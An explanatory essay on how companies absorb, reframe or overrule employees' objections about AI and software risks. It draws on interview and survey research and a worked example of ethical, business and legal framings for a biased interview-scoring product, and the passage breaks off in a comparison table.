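# How objections about AI risk are absorbed, reframed or overruled inside companies

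## What can happen to an objection, and how we know

Companies that build AI systems employ people to look for harm in their products, and many other employees notice risks without being asked. An objection is a claim by someone inside a company that a planned or current action carries an unacceptable risk. The risk may be modest, such as a workplace app that collects too much about its users, or severe, such as an AI model that gives real help to someone making a weapon. Researchers know much more about the modest kind.

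*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023), based on interviews with 21 software engineers, describes one who worked on workplace compliance software. His boss wanted a feature in the phone app "so that we can see where people are all the time". Most users had installed the app on their personal phones, so the engineer proposed a geofence, a boundary around the work site outside which the tracking would switch off. His manager agreed that they could not monitor people's comings and goings, but then called the fix too much work and refused to sign it off.

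That manager overruled the objection. He had the authority to decide, understood the concern, and decided against it. If he had approved the geofence, the objection would have changed the decision. A company absorbs an objection when it accepts it into a procedure without any effect on the decision. In this case, the company might have opened a privacy assessment, entered the concern in a form, passed the form to a working group, and released the feature on schedule with tracking around the clock. A company reframes an objection when it turns it into a different problem, such as legal exposure or bad publicity, and handles that problem instead. The company's lawyers might have treated the matter as one of consent and added a screen on which users agree to the tracking. That would have reduced the firm's legal exposure, but the app would still have tracked people to their homes.

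The first step in sorting a real case is to write down what the objector wanted the company to do differently and check whether the company did it. If it did not, the next step is to find out whether someone with authority answered the objection itself. A manager who says "yes, this invades privacy, and we are going ahead" has overruled it. If there is a ticket number and a completed form but nobody with authority answered the objection, the company has probably absorbed it. If someone answered a different question, such as whether the company is liable or how the decision will look, that suggests the company reframed the objection.

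Real cases are messier than this. One machine-learning researcher whom Widder and colleagues interviewed worried that a face identification project would feed bias and surveillance. He told his managers that the team had too few people to build it and should work on face verification, the easier task of checking whether two pictures show the same person. They agreed. He had changed the decision by reframing his own objection, but the staffing argument would not have stopped a larger team from going back to identification. Another engineer warned a client that rounding map coordinates would wrongly deny some people insurance. The client cut him off and said she did not care, so she can hardly be said to have heard and understood the objection. Outcomes can also change over time. The engineer with the geofence later resigned, and he heard afterwards that the client had cancelled his project.

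Overruling an objection can be the right decision, because the risk may be smaller than the objector thinks or stopping may do more harm than going ahead. The geofence refusal looks weak because the manager accepted the concern and cited only the effort required. It would be easy to defend if the same working hours had been needed to repair a fault that endangered people. Practitioners interviewed for *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) described weighing concerns against other ethical aims (privacy against detection, for example), feasibility and the strength of the evidence. Caution can also prevail over other people's judgement, as when one development team left photographs out of its tool because they carried "too much risk of harm", although frontline practitioners had supported including them.

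### Who objects and who decides

Responsible-AI staff are employees who work, formally or voluntarily, to find and reduce harms from their company's AI products. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), an early account of them, Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people and did ethnographic fieldwork. All 17 worked or had worked at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a headquarters or sizeable office in California. The researchers called them "ethics owners" because companies use "owner" for the person who answers for a project across departments. Two of the 17 were outspoken tech workers without supervisory duties, and the rest led teams or held senior posts. Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020) reports that their titles included responsible AI lead, civil liberties lead, and head of a policy, product or legal team. One of them had turned the Universal Declaration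 of Human Rights into a guideline for screening out problematic clients.

It was often unclear whether ethics owners should report to an inward-facing executive, such as a chief technical officer, or a more outward-facing one, such as a chief legal counsel or a vice president for product. The choice matters because it settles who hears an objection first and what that person will take it to be about. *Too Big a Word*, by Moss and Metcalf of Data & Society, distinguishes four things that people in and around the industry mean by "ethics": moral justice, corporate values, legal risk and compliance. If an employee raises a concern as a matter of justice with a colleague whose job is legal risk, the colleague may reframe it unintentionally. *Ethics Owners*, their later report from the same research, found that some colleagues regarded ethics owners as a compliance function or even an annoyance.

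Compliance and legal staff also object, usually when they see a rule being broken. Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general AI models, have safety teams that study, test for and reduce severe risks from those models. Ordinary engineers object too, though they have no formal responsibility to do so. Most of the engineers Widder and colleagues interviewed were contractors, or worked for firms that sell to other businesses or for companies outside the technology industry. Only one worked at a large technology company at the time.

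Someone other than the objector usually makes the decision. In the engineers' stories, it was a manager or a paying client. In the larger companies that Metcalf and colleagues studied, product teams and executives decided whether a project went ahead. One informant said that as a company matures, responsibility moves up to boards, senior executives and general counsels. Many ethics owners could recommend and persuade, but they had to make their reviews attractive to the teams under review. A senior leader in a research division said people would skip a process they found useless "because they don't have to".

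Metcalf and colleagues feared that ethics work of this sort would be "absorbed", a word they used more broadly than for the fate of a single concern. They saw the work being fitted to three beliefs that the industry already held: that its talented people can judge harms for themselves, that technical fixes solve social problems, and that the market limits what a company can afford to do. A checklist fits all three beliefs, and completing one can leave the impression that ethics "has been done". They also described reframing across the industry, quoting the scholars Greene, Hoffmann and Stark's worry that companies were hearing outside criticism and transforming it into something the critics "might not recognize".

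### Policies that do not reach the work

Decoupling is a lasting gap between an organisation's stated policy and what its teams do. The usual reference is 1977 work by the sociologists Meyer and Rowan. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) gives a recent example. The organisation it describes had well-structured responsible AI governance, but practitioners largely ignored the assessment templates and regarded them as extra paperwork. When asked about possible concerns on a project, one data scientist immediately said there were none.

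Symbolic compliance means adopting structures that look like obedience to a law without changing the practice the law targets. Unlike decoupling, which can involve a policy a company wrote only for itself, symbolic compliance requires a law and someone outside the company who may take the structure as proof of good conduct. A single unread risk assessment can be both. The effect on an objector is similar, because the form, the committee and the written commitment all exist, but using them does not lead to the people who decide.

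### What researchers have studied

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) wrote that relatively little was known about the daily experience of AI ethics workers. The literature has grown quickly since. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies that collected evidence from industry practitioners. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched computer science and other databases by keyword, and followed citations in both directions until they found no new relevant papers. Their search ran to August 2025. They excluded papers that proposed or tested a tool without studying people, and papers on public-sector or academic developers alone. The earliest two studies date from 2019, and 49 appeared in 2024.

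Interviews are by far the most common method in the review, used in 106 studies with an average of 27 participants. Surveys appear in 28 studies and workshops in 26, and some studies combined several methods. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people work and asks them about it as they do it, and only two ran controlled experiments.

The most consistent finding is that companies often rank responsible-AI work below other AI development. Deng and colleagues found reports of this in more than 120 of the 161 papers. Responsible-AI teams are short of staff. Model developers or product teams often set their timelines and budgets, which leaves time for only a shallow check for bias. Leaders frequently push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch, and start-ups find it harder than large companies to make room for the work.

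This is good evidence that objections start at a disadvantage, and it recurs in studies by many different teams from 2019 to 2025. But the three-quarters figure counts papers that mention a problem, not objections that failed, and some of those papers draw on the same kinds of people at the same kinds of company. The review covered responsible-AI work in general and did not track how individual objections ended.

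Deng and colleagues also report progress. Between 2019 and 2022 many developers told interviewers that they had never thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. Later studies found much wider awareness. These studies usually sampled different people, but one researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Fairness testing used to be a motivated individual's project or a reaction to a public scandal, but some teams now do it routinely. Companies have created specialised posts and adopted internal policies with mandatory checklists, audits and steering committees, and some now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. Practitioners say that regulation, including regulation that is only expected, helps them get resources.

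It is harder to say how much this helps an objector. A concern now has more places to go and more colleagues who will understand it. But a form or a committee is also what a company needs to absorb an objection, and in several of the reviewed studies practitioners feared that their own processes were turning into box-ticking. Deng and colleagues warn of symbolic compliance for the same reason. The existence of a review process is therefore weak evidence that it changes decisions. Comparing what a team planned before the review with what it released afterwards would provide stronger evidence, but interviews alone are poorly suited to making that comparison.

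Most of the literature relies on self-reports. *It's about power* does not include the manager's side of the geofence story, and Widder and colleagues acknowledge that their participants volunteered because they had ethical concerns, that memory and the wish to look good may have distorted their accounts, and that the results cannot show how common any concern is. Surveys cover more people but collect less detail from each. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a 2024 survey of 421 developers, over half of whom had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company. This suggests that many developers have had reasons to object, though many of those who felt regret may never have told anyone.

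The samples are also mostly Western. Deng and colleagues give conflicting figures for the share of studies with American participants (about 80% in one place, 38% in another), but only nine of the 161 papers included participants from Asia. About a fifth of the papers had an author with an industry affiliation. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they were reviewing. Such ties can give researchers access that outsiders lack, but they are also some reason to wonder which findings were awkward to publish. The review's main finding is unflattering to the industry, which counts in the review's favour.

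### What is known about frontier labs

Most of the reviewed studies concern older, predictive uses of machine learning, such as scoring or classifying, and few look at generative AI. Deng and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the findings apply to generative AI. They call for research inside frontier labs, naming OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, because the pace and stakes there may produce different organisational dynamics and lines of accountability. A lab founded on worries about AI may listen more readily to safety concerns, though a lab in a close race may have less time for them.

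A few researchers have interviewed staff inside AI companies. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with staff at frontier companies about AI systems that speed up their own development. Every participant from those companies reported regular internal discussion of the subject and said it was encouraged. That is useful evidence against the idea that companies enforce silence about risk. However, the interviews were not about objections, and talking about a risk in general is very different from asking a company to delay a particular model.

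The rest of the evidence comes from documents, reporters, courts and former employees. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and concluded that competition can weaken ethical oversight while its formal structures stay in place. The study used governance documents, public statements and reports, but no interviews. Such sources can show that a company has a review board, but they seldom show what the board did with a given concern, so the conclusion is best treated as a plausible hypothesis.

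Former employees can say more. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) recounts how a group of senior researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic between December 2020 and February 2021 after a disagreement over OpenAI's approach to safety. It also cites a press report on Jan Leike, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 and said publicly that its safety culture and processes had not kept pace with the product and capabilities teams. Leike had seen the company from the inside, as few critics have, but he was also a party to a disagreement and went on to join a competitor. Lawsuits can reveal internal messages and sworn testimony that no interviewer would obtain, though each side picks the material that helps its case. Journalists can check one account against another, but they hear mostly about conflicts that someone wanted to make public.

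A survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), an advocacy group that supports insiders with concerns, may provide more systematic evidence. AIWI has invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer anonymously about how their companies manage risk. It has promised a report and says it will not rank the companies. The group also collects cases in which AI insiders raised concerns, recording what they achieved and what harm they suffered as a result.

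All of these sources probably miss many of the objections that worked. Metcalf and colleagues observed that "companies rarely speak of products they chose not to launch" and tend to keep quiet about biases their own researchers find until someone outside makes them public. An engineer who talks a manager out of a bad feature has no reason to resign, sue or call a reporter. The published cases are therefore a good guide to how companies absorb, reframe and overrule objections, but not to how often they do.

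## Deciding whether to speak, and with what evidence

Published cases also miss the concerns that nobody raised. Employees who notice a risk usually consider the consequences of speaking up and whether anyone would listen, and some then keep quiet. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners, 123 of whom saw ethical issues in their employer's software. About a fifth of those 123 rarely or never told senior colleagues what they thought of those issues, and a quarter felt they could rarely or never intervene.

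The people who did speak up reported more success than the interview studies suggest. Only 27% said sharing their views rarely or never influenced the final product. Those who spoke up most often also reported the most influence, though this may be because people who are listened to keep speaking up. The survey covered issues of every size, including poor accessibility and weak testing, so the 27% figure may not hold for objections that threaten a launch.

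### What speaking can cost

The most obvious risk of speaking up is losing one's job. Engineers told Widder and colleagues that family obligations and high prices made it harder to act on a concern, while savings, low debt and a lack of dependents made it easier. The job market also matters. One engineer in the 2022 study said that every developer he knew had stayed in work through the 2008 crash, and that this gave developers "a responsibility to be sticks in the mud about ethics". In early 2026, by contrast, Andrew Duca, founder of a crypto tax company, told IT Brew that developers doubted they could find another job if they lost theirs. He also thought that high pay led most of them to look away.

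The H-1B visa ties a skilled foreign worker's stay in the United States to a job, so losing the job can mean leaving the country. One interviewee told Widder and colleagues that Indian engineers who lose such a job often have very little time to find another, so they take "whatever is available". A citizen with savings and a visa holder with a family can therefore hold the same view of a feature and reasonably make different choices about whether to voice it.

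Objecting can also damage a reputation. An interviewee who had raised concerns about how a job-matching app vetted employers recalled the director answering that a contract ruled out dismissal, but that the aid sector was small and the interviewee's career in it was "pretty much over". Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) ran three experiments on reactions to people who object on moral grounds. Observers saw objectors as less warm than people who went along. The penalty was smaller for objectors with formal authority, apparently because objecting fits what observers expect of someone in that role. In the last experiment, a virtual team task, participants imposed social sanctions as well as saying that they would. A junior engineer who asks for a delay would therefore probably be penalized more than a director who did the same.

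Keeping quiet has its own risks. Spector's *Supervisor Requests for Unethical Actions* describes employees who weighed a supervisor's likely punishment for refusing against the danger that higher management would find out they had complied and fire them.

Employees also guess how the company will respond to an objection. Miklian and Hoelscher ran the survey of San Francisco Bay Area developers that IT Brew covered. Their paper, *A New Digital Divide?* (2025), reports that 81% of respondents thought their chief executive's or founder's personal beliefs influenced the company's products a fair amount or a great deal. Someone who believes that a feature reflects the founder's convictions has little reason to expect a line manager to withdraw it. According to IT Brew, 74% said they would build a tool that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties", such as a security feature for watching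 citizens. Some of them might well object before building it, so the figure doesn't show how many would stay silent.

### How the risk moves onto one person

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found that responsible-AI staff were often no safer when they raised concerns, even though their companies had hired them to do so. The researchers interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics. They had contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The researchers did not watch product teams at work, so their evidence about life inside companies comes from the interviews.

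Product teams mostly welcomed the ethics workers and said they were happy to help, but launches came first. Leaders set launch dates with investors in mind, and product managers controlled the time and money. A team with a flawed dataset needed money to collect or relabel data, and staff to run a fairness evaluation. Ethics workers sometimes had to persuade the product team to pay for this work from its own budget. Teams often consulted the ethics workers only after training a model, when any serious recommendation risked delaying the launch. A former ethics worker at a large company said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch.

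Ethics was also hard to express in the metrics these companies used to judge work. Teams answered to a "North Star" metric, a headline measure such as revenue or monthly users, and to smaller targets beneath it. Some teams assumed that fairness work would make their models less accurate, so ethics workers had to reassure them before raising anything else. Dave (a pseudonym), who worked in trust and safety, had once heard that getting a chief executive to adopt an ethics metric as a North Star "would have just changed everything".

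Frequent reorganisations undid what persuasion had achieved. Ethics workers got things done by knowing which engineer had influence on a team and which manager would listen, and a reorganisation could break up those relationships. James, a doctoral student who interned at a large technology company, had three bosses in three months and could not get the institutional knowledge he needed to avoid repeating earlier projects.

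These obstacles leave the objector exposed. At a company with a mandatory review, someone's job is to ask awkward questions before release. Most interviewees described no such process, so anyone who wanted a delay had to ask for it personally, often from colleagues whose promotion depended on launching on time. People would remember who had held up the launch if the concern proved groundless, but if it was sound and the team fixed the fault, the harm avoided would not appear in any metric. One interviewee said that "being very loud about putting more brakes on it was a risky thing". Dave left the company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected to be the one to find a serious problem around a launch, and he saw no protection for himself if he had to blow the whistle.

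A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed the fairness team. He said small teams could not audit every product, and each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. He also said that ethical issues "rarely surface" because the company was "well-managed". His point about scale is reasonable, but academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. A director would also hear little about ethical issues if employees had stopped reporting them. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

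Many interviewees said that colleagues from marginalised groups were more likely to feel pressure to speak up. Ayesha, a woman of colour, thought that such people were often the most committed to the work because they had experienced discrimination themselves. She felt she had to speak up whenever she saw something terrible happening, and then had to respond gracefully to hostile criticism. Many interviewees cited Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines, as evidence of the danger of speaking up.

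Survey evidence points partly the other way. Olson and colleagues found that women were more likely than men, and Black respondents more likely than white ones, to feel that their employers valued their opinions on ethical issues. However, the two largest groups in the sample were white men from the Global North and Black women from the Global South, at about 28% each, so the effects of race, sex and country are almost impossible to separate. The result does not show how a Black woman at a Californian company fares compared with her white male colleagues. The interviews address that question more directly, but they are few and mostly concern perceived risks.

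### What engineers felt able to do

Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners between May and August 2022, asking whether they had ever had ethical concerns about software they had to work on, and then drew their interviewees from this group. They recruited respondents through Twitter, message boards, a developer meetup and the blog of the programming site Stack Overflow. Respondents had a median of 15 years' coding experience, 68 lived in North America, and 80 identified as male. They raised military uses most often (17 respondents), followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

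A concern was harder to resolve when it called more of the business into question. When the engineer warned about rounded map coordinates, his client dismissed the warning and his manager threatened to fire him. The same engineer also reported a possible fault in software that simulated construction cranes. Several high-profile crane accidents had occurred and everyone was nervous, and the company investigated at once and found a data entry error. An engineer at a payday lender thought the whole business model was wrong, and saw no point in telling the founders to close their company. "It's not really a concern you can raise," he said.

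Some engineers refused outright. One, who worked on hospital software, told his manager that he would not endanger patients by rushing out an update and that the manager would have to write him up or fire him. Management then reassessed the update. Others deliberately built a poor version or only pretended to do the work, which avoided a confrontation but gave the company no reason to reconsider. A handful moved to another project, including one who said, "I didn't kill the project, but I also didn't contribute to it." Rob Howard, who runs an AI education company, told IT Brew that many organisations will agree to such a move. Moving solves the employee's problem but usually leaves the product unchanged.

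One interviewee thought that managers would take an ultimatum more seriously if they stood to lose a large group of employees. Duca recommended finding colleagues with the same doubts to avoid looking like a "complainer". But many of the engineers had felt alone, and some became ill. The engineer from the crane and map cases once vomited in the car park before work because of what his employer wanted him to do. Some respondents found it harder to challenge a friendly boss, and one interviewee said that working remotely had made it easier to care less about his manager's opinion.

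### Refusing without calling anything wrong

Politeness can change what an objector says, or stop the objection altogether. Researchers in organisational communication use the term "moral mum effect" for people's reluctance to call something at work unethical, even when they privately think it is. They attribute this reluctance to the threat to the other person's "face", the public image that people try to keep up. Telling a manager that a plan is unethical comes closer to criticising the manager than telling them it costs too much.

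In *Denying What Workers Believe Are Unethical Workplace Requests*, Bisel and Kramer (2014) asked 234 working adults to write a reply to a short scenario. In it, a boss, a coworker or a subordinate, depending on the version, asks an office manager to write a company cheque for the requester's personal lunch. The researchers had removed 37 people who did not privately consider the request unethical, so all 234 did. Only 14% gave a moral reason in their reply, while 68% cited company policy.

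The scenario probably widened that gap, because participants were told that the expense broke company policy and would use up the month's discretionary funds, but had to supply the word "unethical" themselves. They also didn't face a real boss, so the experiment is better evidence of how people word a refusal than of whether they would refuse.

People were reluctant to give moral reasons, and the listener's rank made no significant difference to this. But 30% of those who answered a boss mentioned financial harm to the organisation, compared with 8% of those who answered a subordinate and 3% of those who answered a coworker. This suggests that many moral concerns reach senior people as remarks about rules or budgets. Others never reach them, and Bisel and Kramer cite interview research in which 85% of people recalled keeping an important matter from a supervisor for fear of harming the relationship.

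*RAI Advocacy*, by Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu, connects the effect to people who promote responsible AI inside large technology companies, because low status makes it harder to call a colleague's work unethical. One ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that she very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams because the words were loaded. Her choice may have been wise, but a manager who hears only about rules and product quality may conclude that nobody thinks the product is wrong. The habit also fails people when no rule exists, and written policy can easily lag behind a new AI product. Bisel and Kramer worry that employees who always lean on policy will be out of practice when they meet a new kind of misconduct. Duran and colleagues cite research on "moral contagion", which found that employees dissent on ethical grounds more readily when their leaders talk about ethics.

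### The demand for numbers

Employees who do speak up are often asked for data. Companies listen to numbers because numbers fit the way they already make decisions. A team can track a measured gap on the same dashboard as revenue and set a target for closing it. Numbers also seem not to depend on who reports them. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) draws on interviews with 75 technologists between 2021 and 2023. One engineer complained that model cards, short documents about a model's performance and proper uses, were "subjective" because someone else might fill them in differently. His team was building tools to generate the answers automatically, and he was not sure the task needed a person at all.

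Measurement has helped many people who worry about AI. In the Gender Shades project, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru documented disparities by gender and skin type in facial recognition systems. Witnesses have cited the results before the US Congress, and Widder calls such documentation crucial in some ways. Once an error rate has been measured, a manager can no longer dismiss the complaint as one person's impression.

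In Widder's view, the trouble with giving numbers more weight is that first-hand experience then gets less. The only woman of colour on a virtual reality team asked for a choice of skin colours for the hands that users see, and for a way to operate the software with one hand. She cited papers on why diversity helps a product. When that failed, she pointed out that the device gave her white hands. She eventually heard that "nobody asked for it", and the team made the hands grey. This is one person's account, and she did bring evidence, so better data might not have saved her proposal. Usage figures could hardly have helped her, because they leave out people who cannot operate the product.

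People can even treat a lack of data as a reason not to worry. One maker of deepfakes (realistic fake videos) told Widder that about 90% of deepfakes were pornography. He wanted an "objective" debate, but then played the problem down because "no one really knows" how many users make pornographic ones.

A demand for data can also delay an objection inside a company. James, the intern with three bosses, had to measure the merits of adding friction to a platform that made its money from engagement. To convince the company, his team had to show that leaving the platform alone would lose more money than throttling it. He compared this to predicting the future and never saw evidence that strong while he was there. Ali and colleagues add that the company's data systems were poorly suited to producing such evidence. Meanwhile, work to increase engagement continued.

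The burden of proof falls on people who object to a feature. The feature goes ahead unless someone shows that it does harm, and the product team often controls the data and engineering time needed to show this. Some harms can only be measured after release. Even a finished measurement may not resolve the objection. When ethics workers recommended fairness toolkits, engineers asked what score they had to reach ("Is it 80%? 85%?"), and often there was no legal or agreed answer. Several ethics workers were spending their time trying to define suitable metrics, and if a product ships during that work, the company has absorbed the objection.

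Still, companies have good reasons to ask for evidence. Anyone can imagine many possible harms from a large product, and each investigation takes time from other work, including work on other harms. Some concerns are also mistaken. Dave often met the fear that ethics recommendations would make models less accurate, and found that in practice they did not. Asking for data would have settled that objection too. Evidence can also protect junior people. In the interviews by Ali and colleagues, outcomes varied with personalities and office politics, and a manager who asks for no evidence may act on the concerns of people he or she likes. The virtual reality developer feared that colleagues would attribute her views to "quirks" of her identity, and a test result is harder to dismiss that way.

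The crane case suggests a way to keep the filter without the delay. The engineer reported a plausible fault in the simulation, and the company, which had the data and the staff, looked into it without requiring him to prove it first. This standard is much lower than the one James faced, and it is sensible whenever a check takes little time or money or the possible harm is severe. Widder also proposes "humble technical practices", in which people who present a measurement say what it cannot capture. Where nobody can measure a risk yet, a manager can still ask how the harm would happen, who would suffer it and what early sign would confirm it. A manager who wants more evidence should say who will collect the data, by what date, and whether the launch will wait. If the launch will not wait and nobody has time to collect the data, the employee can reasonably treat the request as a refusal.

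## Choosing between an ethical, a business and a legal argument

An employee can present the same concern as a wrong to people (an ethical framing), a cost to the company (a business framing) or a breach of a rule (a legal framing). The legal version often gets further than the ethical one, more because it can change who decides than because companies fear fines, which is the usual explanation. A fine is a cost like any other, and managers accept costs every day. The manager in the geofence case could agree that the tracking was intrusive and still refuse the fix, because the release needed no one else's consent. If the company had required a privacy lawyer to approve the app, the engineer could have taken his concern to someone with the power to block the release.

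### How advocates word a concern

Duran and colleagues interviewed 22 people who promote responsible AI, 16 of them at the company where two of the researchers worked. Only eight had responsible AI in their job descriptions. Six more trained or advised product teams as volunteers, and the other eight raised the subject when it came up in their ordinary work. None had formal training in negotiation. The researchers drew 14 strategies from the interviews, some for getting colleagues to care about a risk and others for getting the work done once they cared.

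Several of the 14 replaced the ethical argument with another one. One advocate tried not to keep saying "responsible AI" to a product team and talked about good user experience instead. Another had noticed that the vocabulary could provoke people into campaigning against a workshop on possible harms. To avoid this, the advocate would run much the same exercise without the label, asking the team to imagine three things happening a year from now and then asking how they could reduce the risk.

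Other advocates made a business case, saying that users expect care from the company and that a responsible product would stand out in the market. This could fail too. One of them worked with several managers on a presentation to an executive, arguing that the company should care about the issue because customers did. Despite the business argument, the executive kept bringing the conversation back to race and took the presentation as a claim that the technology was racist.

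Where a company had an internal policy, advocates relied on it. One said that a review committee had introduced a minimum bar, and that a team below it "cannot ship". Another compared policy to a hammer and recommended tapping the nail into place before hitting it hard. Many preferred not to mention the policy while persuasion might still work, which makes sense for people who will need the same team's cooperation on the next product.

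Advocates also linked responsible AI to privacy and security, which their companies took far more seriously. One team thought of responsible AI as extra work until an advocate pointed out that its decision not to run AI on confidential emails was already a responsible-AI measure, because it protected privacy. Privacy probably owes much of its standing to law, so an advocate who compares a fairness problem to a privacy problem is relying partly on the law's authority. Deng and colleagues report that in the earlier studies privacy was the main concern practitioners raised, because of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's consumer privacy act. Four surveys in their review asked practitioners to rank responsible-AI concerns, and privacy came first in all four.

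Duran and colleagues relied on self-reports and did not test whether any of the strategies worked. They also note that the political climate in the United States favoured responsible AI at the time of the interviews, and that advocacy may look different at companies eager to follow a change in politics. An argument based on internal policy loses its basis if the company drops that policy.

### What has moved companies to act

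For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) looked for past successes in getting companies to prioritize responsible AI. Between July and September 2023 they interviewed 16 people from 13 companies who had seen, or had some control over, how their company set its responsible-AI priorities. All 16 named fear of bad press as a major motive, and nearly all named legal compliance. Several kept a list of other companies' public failures to use in conversations with colleagues. A participant in finance doubted that any company would care much about fairness "until it starts hurting their wallets".

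Bad press and legal risk also increase each other. One participant explained that publicity makes a lawsuit more likely, and that even a weak lawsuit may reach discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. Embarrassing messages can then become public even if the company wins. A lawyer who considers only the chance of losing in court will therefore underestimate what the company stands to lose.

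Business arguments worked for some participants, but they can conflict with other ethical aims. One participant told a team that wanted as much data as possible that a more transparent product would get people to talk more, "and that means more data for us". Someone worried about excessive data collection would have little reason to welcome that result. Deng and colleagues found similar worries in their review, where researchers in several studies warned that profit arguments can turn responsible AI into a branding exercise, with companies adopting ethical practices only where these suit the business.

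To win resources, practitioners in the reviewed studies cited the GDPR, finance and healthcare rules, and the then-forthcoming EU AI Act. These laws gave them a justification that the whole organisation could recognise, whatever individual teams thought about ethics. The legal argument was particularly effective where legal and compliance departments were well established. Such departments already have budgets and executives' attention, so an employee with a new concern can draw on their authority.

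Expected regulation supports an argument less reliably than a law in force does. A participant in Wang and colleagues' study worked at a financial company that already followed stricter rules than the law required, in case the law changed. Others saw voluntary work as a way to persuade regulators that stricter rules were unnecessary. But another participant in finance saw the unpredictability of future rules as a reason to do no more than the law required, because extra work done now might conflict with them. If legislators abandon a bill, an argument based on it becomes much weaker.

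Law can also hinder the objector. Five of the 16 participants described regulation, "real or imagined", that had hampered responsible-AI work. A common problem was restrictions on collecting or using sensitive data, such as gender, that a team needs to measure whether a model treats groups differently. One participant's company collected pronouns as a substitute. If an employee takes a suspicion of bias to the legal department, the department may therefore tell them not to collect the data needed to test it.

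### What a legal argument needs

The reasons practitioners gave for success and failure suggest that a legal argument is most likely to delay a launch when there is a specific rule, someone can credibly enforce it, someone inside the company can withhold approval, and a written record would make the company liable if it went ahead. No study has tested this combination, so it is an inference from interviews.

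A specific rule leaves less room for interpretation. A participant from a social media company told Wang and colleagues that it was often very unclear what a regulation required or prohibited. If a law requires only "appropriate" testing, a product team can usually interpret it so that its existing tests are enough. That is much harder if the law requires a bias test before release and specifies which groups to compare.

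The rule also needs an enforcer, such as a regulator, a court or a large customer with a contract, who can discover a breach and penalize the company for it. A promise to be responsible gives an objector very little support if there is no agreed standard for keeping it. Companies were competing to look responsible about generative AI when Wang and colleagues did their interviews, but one participant said that nobody could tell a company it was doing too little, because "no one agrees on what's enough".

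Rules and regulators may still change little if nobody inside the company can say no. Deng and colleagues discuss a small group of studies in finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied. Organisations there often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely supported it properly or assigned people with the necessary expertise, so the testing stayed improvised. By contrast, the advocate's review committee could keep a product from shipping. An objector should check whether a given committee really has that power before relying on it.

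A written record matters because a company can plausibly claim ignorance of a spoken warning, but hardly of a dated test result that an employee sent to the responsible manager with the text of the rule. Under the GDPR, authorities setting a fine must consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent. Lawyers can often keep their own advice out of court, but the underlying test result usually remains available to the other side. The record also means that whoever approves the launch has personally accepted a known risk. One participant in Wang and colleagues' study said that executives worry about their "personal brand" as well as about the company.

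If an employee writes "this is illegal" and is wrong, colleagues have an easy reason to ignore the next warning. It is safer to describe the finding, quote the rule and ask the person responsible for compliance whether the product may go ahead.

### One concern, three arguments

In this invented example, a company is about to release software that scores recorded job interviews. A tester finds that it gives lower scores to applicants who stammer. Fixing this would delay the release by four weeks and cost $10 million in lost sales. The company's lawyers estimate that launching on time would carry a 5% chance of a $20 million fine under discrimination law, and they think the fix would remove that risk.

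The expected cost of the fine is its size multiplied by its probability:

0.05 × $20 million = $1 million.

The delay costs ten times the expected fine. The fine alone would justify the delay only if its probability exceeded 50%, or if the fine exceeded $200 million with the probability unchanged. An executive who treats the fine as a business cost will therefore launch on time. The calculation leaves out the harm to applicants because the company does not bear it.

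A business argument would have to identify another $9 million in expected losses. The tester could try to show, for instance, that bad publicity has a 10% chance of losing the company contracts worth more than $90 million. That might be true, but the sales team knows the customers better than the tester and has a strong incentive to give a lower estimate.

Now suppose the company does not release any hiring product until a named lawyer has confirmed in writing that it complies with discrimination law. The lawyer has to decide whether the software puts disabled applicants at a disadvantage without a job-related reason, not whether compliance is worth $10 million. The test result suggests that it does, so the lawyer refuses to confirm compliance. The launch is delayed by four weeks, and the company has spent $10 million to avoid an expected fine of $1 million.

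Some executives would call that a bad trade, and they might be right about a minor paperwork breach, because a condition of launch stops a product for a small breach as firmly as for a large one. But a company that compares the fine with the profit at every launch will break the law whenever that is profitable. Regulators may eventually notice the pattern, and then the 5% and the $20 million will both be poor estimates for the next product.

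In many companies a senior executive could overrule the lawyer and go back to comparing costs. But overruling the lawyer means signing a document that mentions the test result, which may change the figures. Suppose the document raises the chance of a fine to 20%, and the regulator would fine a knowing breach $60 million. The expected cost of the fine is then $12 million, which is more than the cost of the delay, so the legal argument wins even if the executive treats the fine as just another cost.

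The tester could put the concern in any of these forms:

| Argument | What the tester writes | Who has to answer | What can end the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | "People who stammer will lose jobs they could do well." | Nobody in particular. The product manager may feel obliged to reply. | Sympathy, or no reply |
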